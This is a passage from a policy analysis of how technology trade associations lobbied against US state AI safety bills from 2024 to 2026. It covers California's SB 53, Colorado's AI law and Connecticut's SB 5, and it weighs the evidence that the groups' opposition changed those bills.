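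CCIA's position on the bill is unclear. Broadband Breakfast noted that CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill in July, but that is weak evidence of opposition. The outlet listed an open question for a December 1 panel, where Schruers was due to speak, about whether CCIA would accept a floor.

The groups also have little time. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority, where the groups would need Democratic votes to restore a ceiling.

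## Results in the states and how much the groups caused

California, New York and Illinois all enacted frontier safety laws despite opposition from trade associations, but the California and New York laws are much weaker than earlier versions of the bills. The best evidence that opponents changed a bill is from California, where legislative staff wrote that the sponsor of SB 53 had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", partly by removing outside audits. The evidence is weaker in most other cases, because governors, investors, courts and sometimes sponsors also acted to weaken or block the bills. The groups won less often in 2026, when Connecticut and Illinois enacted bills the groups had opposed.

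### What happened to the main bills

| Bill | Groups' position | Outcome | Main changes to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Vetoed | Perjury penalty and new regulator removed, and duty of care lowered |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Opposed | Signed, then rewritten in 2026 | Audits removed before passage, and ban on releasing dangerous models removed afterwards |
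| California SB 53 (2025) | Opposed, or opposed unless amended | Signed | Audits removed and maximum penalty cut by 90% |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Opposed | Signed | Audit rules made more detailed and their start delayed to 2028 |
| Tennessee SB 2171 (2026) | NetChoice opposed it | Died without a Senate vote | Duties on frontier developers removed |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Several groups opposed it | Signed, delayed, then replaced before it took effect | Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination removed |
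| Connecticut SB 2 (2024 and 2025) | Business groups resisted it | Passed the Senate twice, with no House vote | Algorithmic discrimination rules removed in 2025 |
| Connecticut SB 5 (2026) | NetChoice opposed it and CCIA asked for a veto | Signed | Of the frontier rules other states adopted, only whistleblower protections became law |
| Virginia HB 2094 (2025) | Industry groups opposed it | Vetoed | Never became law |
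| Texas HB 149 (2025) | NetChoice opposed it | Signed | Replaced a much broader draft |

None of these bills lost a floor vote. Governors did more than legislators to stop or weaken them. Two governors vetoed bills, Kathy Hochul had the RAISE Act rewritten, and Connecticut's House twice declined to vote on a bill that Governor Ned Lamont opposed.

### California's SB 53

About eight months after the veto of SB 1047, the California Senate voted 37 to 0 for SB 53, a narrower bill from state senator Scott Wiener that relied on disclosure.

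In July 2025, Wiener accepted a suggestion from Assembly staff to add yearly outside audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared self-assessment by developers to letting students grade their own exams. Staff acknowledged that few qualified auditors existed and proposed starting the audits in 2030 to give the market time to develop. They also cited New York's RAISE Act as a precedent, although its sponsors had already dropped its audit requirement.

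On August 12, the Consumer Technology Association (2025), or CTA, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 53 and four other AI bills if they reached him in their current form. It objected mainly to SB 53's new audit rule, which it called unworkable. It also warned that enacting any of the five bills would probably lower California's place in CTA's ranking of states friendly to innovation. CTA also objected to measuring computing power by cost, as SB 1047 had done, but this criticism did not apply to SB 53, which counted operations.

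Wiener removed the audits on September 5, less than two months after adding them. Six days later, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, listed CTA, Chamber of Progress, BSA and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents. CCIA, TechNet and CalChamber opposed the bill "unless amended". NetChoice and R Street did not register a position. Committee staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

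In a joint letter about the September text, CCIA, TechNet and CalChamber thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and asked for more, whereas CalChamber had said no amendment could fix SB 1047. The table compares the main changes between July and September with the joint letter and CTA's August letter.

| Change to SB 53 | What the letters said |
|---|---|
| Outside audits removed | CTA had made them its main objection |
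| Maximum penalty cut from $10 million to $1 million | The joint letter still called $1 million excessive for a paperwork error |
| 30-day period for fixing minor violations removed | The joint letter asked for at least 60 days |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties raised from $100 million to $500 million | The joint letter objected to judging developers by their size |
| Risk assessments of internal use no longer published, with summaries sent to the state in confidence | The joint letter wanted less frequent reports and stronger protection for secrets |
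| Contractors excluded from whistleblower protections | The joint letter opposed special whistleblower rules for AI companies |
| Theft of a model reportable only if it causes death or injury | Neither letter mentioned it |

Only the removal of the audits closely matches a published demand. The higher revenue threshold went against what CCIA, TechNet and CalChamber wanted. They had a good argument, because Newsom's expert working group had warned that small companies could build risky models and had advised against thresholds based on a developer's size. The working group also favored independent evaluation, so removing the audits went against its advice too.

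Newsom signed the bill on September 29. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) said that the bill built on the working group's report and that the country had no comprehensive federal AI framework. He also praised the clause that lets a federal incident-reporting rule replace the state's. That clause partly addressed the complaint about a patchwork of state laws.

Besides the bill's text, developers' positions had changed since the veto of SB 1047. Anthropic, which had given that bill only cautious support, became the first major developer to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called the new law "a positive step". TechNet and CalChamber were still opposed, but they could no longer claim that the leading AI companies were united against the bill. Anthropic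 wrote in its letter of support that, without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs.

### Connecticut's three attempts

James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, spent three years trying to pass a broad AI law. His 2024 bill, SB 2, resembled Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination. It passed the Senate but died in the House after Governor Lamont, also a Democrat, signaled that he would veto it.

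Maroney tried again in 2025 with another bill numbered SB 2. That May he removed the bill's algorithmic discrimination rules shortly before the Senate passed it, leaving disclosure to consumers, incentives for AI safety and worker retraining, according to Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles*. The House still did not vote on it. Maroney said that venture capitalists' views were "permeating the Trump administration" and spreading to the states.

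In 2026 he returned with SB 5, which covered companion chatbots, the use of AI in employment decisions and whistleblowers at frontier developers. In testimony on March 3, NetChoice (2026) praised the bill's worker training programs. It asked legislators to pass those programs separately and to wait for a federal framework before regulating AI more broadly. NetChoice reminded them that Lamont's administration had worried about a patchwork of state laws the year before, and it listed three states where it had won permanent injunctions against age-verification laws.

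One of its constitutional objections was serious. The March version of the bill barred companies from offering minors a chatbot that might foreseeably put agreeing with a user ahead of "factual accuracy". A state official enforcing that rule could end up deciding which answers on religion or politics were accurate. A narrower rule against encouraging self-harm would have been easier for Connecticut to defend.

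NetChoice was less convincing when it called the employment rules largely redundant. Existing law bars employers from discriminating, whether or not they use AI, but it does not generally require them to tell rejected applicants that software helped make the decision, explain the rejection, or let applicants correct mistaken data. SB 5 would have required all three. Without that notice, applicants who didn't know an employer had used AI would have trouble using the older laws.

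NetChoice also claimed that many state AI duties "directly conflict", but it named no two duties that a company could not both obey.

Lamont signed SB 5 even though CCIA had asked him to veto it. According to Newsday's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), the law bars companion chatbots from interacting with minors unless the company has programmed them not to encourage self-destructive behavior and gives parents tools to manage their use. In 2025, Lamont had shared the groups' concern about differing state laws, but that concern did not stop him from signing a bill he found acceptable.

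### Colorado's law

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024 despite what he called "reservations", according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators then spent two years trying to revise it.

Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of the original law, introduced a bill in May 2025 to narrow it significantly. Many technology companies thought the changes were too small, and the bill died in the last hours of the session. Brianna Titone, its House sponsor, told Pluribus News that venture capitalists were still unhappy after months of negotiation. Polis and other officials separately tried and failed to postpone the law until January 2027.

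Legislators came back for a special session in August 2025. They could not agree on a rewrite, so they moved the start date from February to June 30, 2026.

That month, CTA told Newsom that Colorado's law had become "mired" in a contentious effort to fix unintended consequences, and warned California not to repeat the mistake. This was accurate but left out that part of the delay came from the technology sector's rejection of a narrower bill. Opponents can therefore use an unresolved fight in one state as an argument in another.

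Pressure on Colorado's AI law increased in April 2026, after xAI sued to block it and the Justice Department asked to join the case. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reported that Attorney General Phil Weiser said he would not enforce the law that summer while new legislation was pending.

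Rodriguez then sponsored a replacement, SB 26-189. The House passed it 57 to 6 on May 9, according to PPC Land (2026), and Polis signed it on May 14, less than seven weeks before the original law would have taken effect.

Colorado's new law removes the old law's central requirement, a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. Companies must still disclose their use of automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, and those people gain certain rights. The law still applies to a broad range of AI uses, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). It takes effect in January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

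### Virginia and Texas

Virginia's HB 2094 also aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March 2025, arguing that it would burden small companies in particular and that existing laws protected consumers. Both arguments were common in the groups' letters, but they were also familiar Republican objections to business regulation.

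Michelle Maldonado, the Democratic delegate who sponsored the bill, told Pluribus News that there was "lots of coordinated effort" to stop such bills in the states. She had seen the lobbying firsthand, but she also had a reason to blame it for her bill's failure. Her comment is better evidence that a campaign existed than that it persuaded Youngkin.

In Texas, Republican representative Giovanni Capriglione wrote an algorithmic discrimination bill and then overhauled it after complaints from business groups and free-market advocates. The resulting bill, HB 149, bans developing or using AI for certain harmful purposes but does not require companies to check most of their systems for bias.

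NetChoice opposed the milder bill too. It accepted the parts on government abuse and child sexual abuse material but objected to rules on viewpoint-based content moderation and to an unclear definition of "intent". The bill depended on a developer's purpose, so NetChoice feared that a loose reading of "intent" would make developers liable when users prompted a model to produce something illegal.

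Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 in June 2025. NetChoice failed to stop the final bill, but opponents of the first draft got much of what they wanted. Counting Texas only as a defeat for NetChoice would leave out the changes to the bill, which were more important.

### Ways to test for influence

Four kinds of evidence can help show whether a group changed a bill:

- **Matching edits.** A group asks in writing for a specific change, and lawmakers then make it.
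- **Officials' own accounts.** A sponsor, governor or staff member says why the text changed.
- **Timing.** The change follows the request closely, and nothing else happened in between that would explain it.
- **Comparison.** Similar bills do better where no group campaigned against them.

An edit that matches a group's request may have other causes, since another group may have asked for the same edit or the sponsor may already have planned it. Officials may credit a group to flatter an ally, or blame lobbyists for a compromise the officials wanted anyway. Timing is weak evidence at the end of a session, when many groups make requests and sponsors change many things at once.

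The groups concentrate on bills that might pass, so states without a campaign tend to be states without a serious bill. This makes it hard to measure the groups' effect by comparing states with and without campaigns, which would be the best test if the groups chose states at random. Algorithmic discrimination bills failed in Georgia, Iowa, Maryland and New Mexico in 2025, but most state bills fail in any year.

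The share of bills enacted is weak evidence of lobbying's effect unless we also know how many would have passed without it. Clark (2025) relied on that share in *Tech Industry’s Battle against AI Regulation in CA & More*, writing that the industry seemed to be "faring well" because only about 120 of more than 1,000 AI bills had become law.

### Applying the tests to SB 53

The removal of audits from SB 53 passes three of the four tests. CTA had asked for it in writing, Wiener removed the audits about three weeks later, and legislative staff listed the removal first among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The staff had themselves recommended the audits, so they had little reason to exaggerate the opponents' part in removing them.

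This is strong evidence that opposition changed the bill, but only moderate evidence that CTA did. Staff did not say which opponents had persuaded Wiener. Experts and companies commenting on the working group's draft had also complained of a shortage of qualified evaluators. In the signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), Wiener thanked Newsom and his administration for "working with us to refine the legislation". Wiener needed Newsom's signature, and Newsom's aides may have asked for some of the same cuts.

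The staff's list also includes limiting certain incident reports to cases "that actually result in harm", so opponents probably won California's narrower rule on reporting stolen models, which New York later copied. No published letter connects that change to a particular trade association, so the evidence that any one group caused it is weak.

Opponents in New York, California and Illinois all argued against audit requirements by saying that qualified auditors were scarce. Sponsors removed the requirements in New York and California in 2025, but Illinois legislators kept them in 2026, even after TechNet and NetChoice testified. The argument was therefore not enough by itself to get audits removed. One difference was that OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the Illinois bill.

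CCIA and Chamber of Progress opposed all four main frontier bills in some form. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the other three became law. The groups' opposition cannot explain why the results differed, because it was present each time. Support from frontier developers fits the results better, because SB 53 and SB 315 had it and SB 1047 mostly did not. But developers may have supported the later bills because earlier opposition had made those bills milder, so the trade associations may still have had an indirect effect.

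### Applying the tests to Colorado

The evidence from Colorado is mixed. Technology companies wanted a much narrower law, and the final version is much narrower. The House sponsor of the 2025 rewrite said venture capitalists remained dissatisfied with it, which is moderate evidence that the industry as a whole held out for more concessions. She did not mention NetChoice, CCIA or any other trade association, so the evidence that those groups caused the repeal is weak.

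Colorado legislators might have replaced the law even if no trade association had lobbied against it, because the other causes were unusually strong. Polis had doubts from the start, and Rodriguez himself concluded that the original law needed narrowing. By May 2026, legislators also faced a court order, a federal challenge and a deadline a few weeks away.

The lobbying probably had more effect on when and how much Colorado's law changed than on whether it changed. If the technology sector had accepted Rodriguez's 2025 bill, Colorado might have kept more of the law's original duties. By waiting a year, companies got a law that did not require them to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

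### Other explanations

**Companies' own lobbying.** Large developers and venture capital firms contacted lawmakers directly as well as through trade associations. Their requests often overlapped with those in the groups' letters, so a change to a bill that matches a group's letter may have come from a company's request. Trade associations exist partly to make requests that their members would also make, and in such cases there may be no meaningful way to divide the credit.

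**Governors' economic worries.** Craig Albright of BSA told Pluribus News in May 2025 that officials feared being "hurt economically" if they moved too fast. That fear would explain why governors of both parties blocked or weakened bills. The industry may have contributed to it, since it regularly argued that companies would leave. But governors also have their own reasons to protect jobs and tax revenue, and Newsom had warned about overregulation before the groups asked him to veto SB 1047.

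Federal threats cannot explain the veto of SB 1047 or Youngkin's veto of HB 2094, because both came before the House proposed its moratorium in May 2025. They matter more for later bills. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, dropped a broad AI and child safety bill under pressure from both industry and the White House, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*, which summarizes a Politico article. As with Tennessee's SB 2171, the bill faced both kinds of pressure at once, so the outcome alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

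Meta funded two new super PACs in 2025, and the wider AI industry funded another. Jenkins (2025) reported that their spending could pass $100 million by the 2026 elections, with much of it aimed at state races and policy fights. A legislator might drop a bill for fear of facing a well-funded opponent rather than because of a letter from NetChoice.

Sponsors sometimes change a bill because a critic is right. SB 1047's first version required a certification about a model before anyone could test it, and the sponsor of Colorado's law wanted to narrow it himself. A group that points out a real flaw influences the bill by helping lawmakers improve it. Critics of the industry often count every amendment as a victory for lobbyists and a defeat for safety, including amendments that are ordinary legislative work.

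### How conditions changed in 2026

The December 2025 executive order did not stop the states for long. In June 2026, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that legislators had introduced more AI bills than in 2025, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon had joined Connecticut in passing chatbot laws that year. Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor of Illinois's SB 315, dismissed the order's threat. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," she said in Newsday's version of the AP story.

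However, the states had partly adjusted to earlier opposition. The same story described the new bills as more targeted than the broad measures that governors had vetoed or derailed, and Connecticut's SB 5 and Colorado's replacement law fit that description. The groups may therefore have had a lasting effect on what sponsors were willing to propose, which votes and vetoes would not show.

Public opinion was also moving against the industry. Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, said that lawmakers became more interested in regulating AI "as the polling got more negative". Kudon opposed many of the bills, so he had no reason to overstate their popularity. PYMNTS listed children's safety, jobs and privacy among voters' main concerns, along with resistance to new data centers.

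After dropping his bill, Fiefia defeated a state senator whom the super PAC Leading the Future had supported, and then said he would revive the bill. His win gave other legislators a reason to doubt that industry spending was a serious threat to them, although one race in Utah does not prove that voters everywhere reward such bills.

Supporters of regulation also had more money by 2026. Advocacy groups, some with funding connected to Anthropic, could afford to keep lobbyists in state capitals all year. This reduced an advantage that the trade associations had held since before the first AI safety bills. The funding connected to Anthropic also let opponents argue that the company was using regulation to hold back competitors. Anthropic replied that the rules it supported applied only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

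Many industry lobbyists stopped trying to block all state rules and began asking states to make their laws more alike. OpenAI called its version of this strategy "reverse federalism". Part of the free-market side moved in the same direction. In October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute, which had supported the ten-year federal moratorium in 2025, published *Regulating the Frontier*, a study of the three frontier laws. It calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Anthropic had made a similar case for SB 53.

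CCIA has changed its position less. It published its survey of the year's state AI laws on December 1, 2026. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) says that nearly every state that held a legislative session in 2026 considered a bill to regulate AI, with interest from both parties. CCIA named California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York as especially active on AI safety, and said it expected more bills in 2027.

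CCIA accepted that many proposals addressed "legitimate concerns". Megan Stokes, its state policy director, asked for a consistent national approach and "targeted, practical safeguards" that hold the appropriate people accountable for harmful conduct. This is more conciliatory than the 2024 letters that dismissed catastrophic risks as theoretical. But the emphasis on harmful conduct repeats the old argument for regulating uses of AI instead of its development, and CCIA still objects to complex compliance rules and broad liability.

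The next contests may involve stricter bills. In September 2026, Massachusetts legislators were considering one that could go further than the laws in California, New York and Illinois. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida, a Republican-led state, was trying that month to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

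On November 18, Newsom proposed giving California the power to shut down AI systems in an emergency, setting minimum safety standards for developers and requiring outside oversight. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) also mentions a limit on AI systems improving themselves. Fourteen months earlier, opponents had persuaded Wiener to drop a similar oversight provision from SB 53. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor will decide whether to sign any bill that results.
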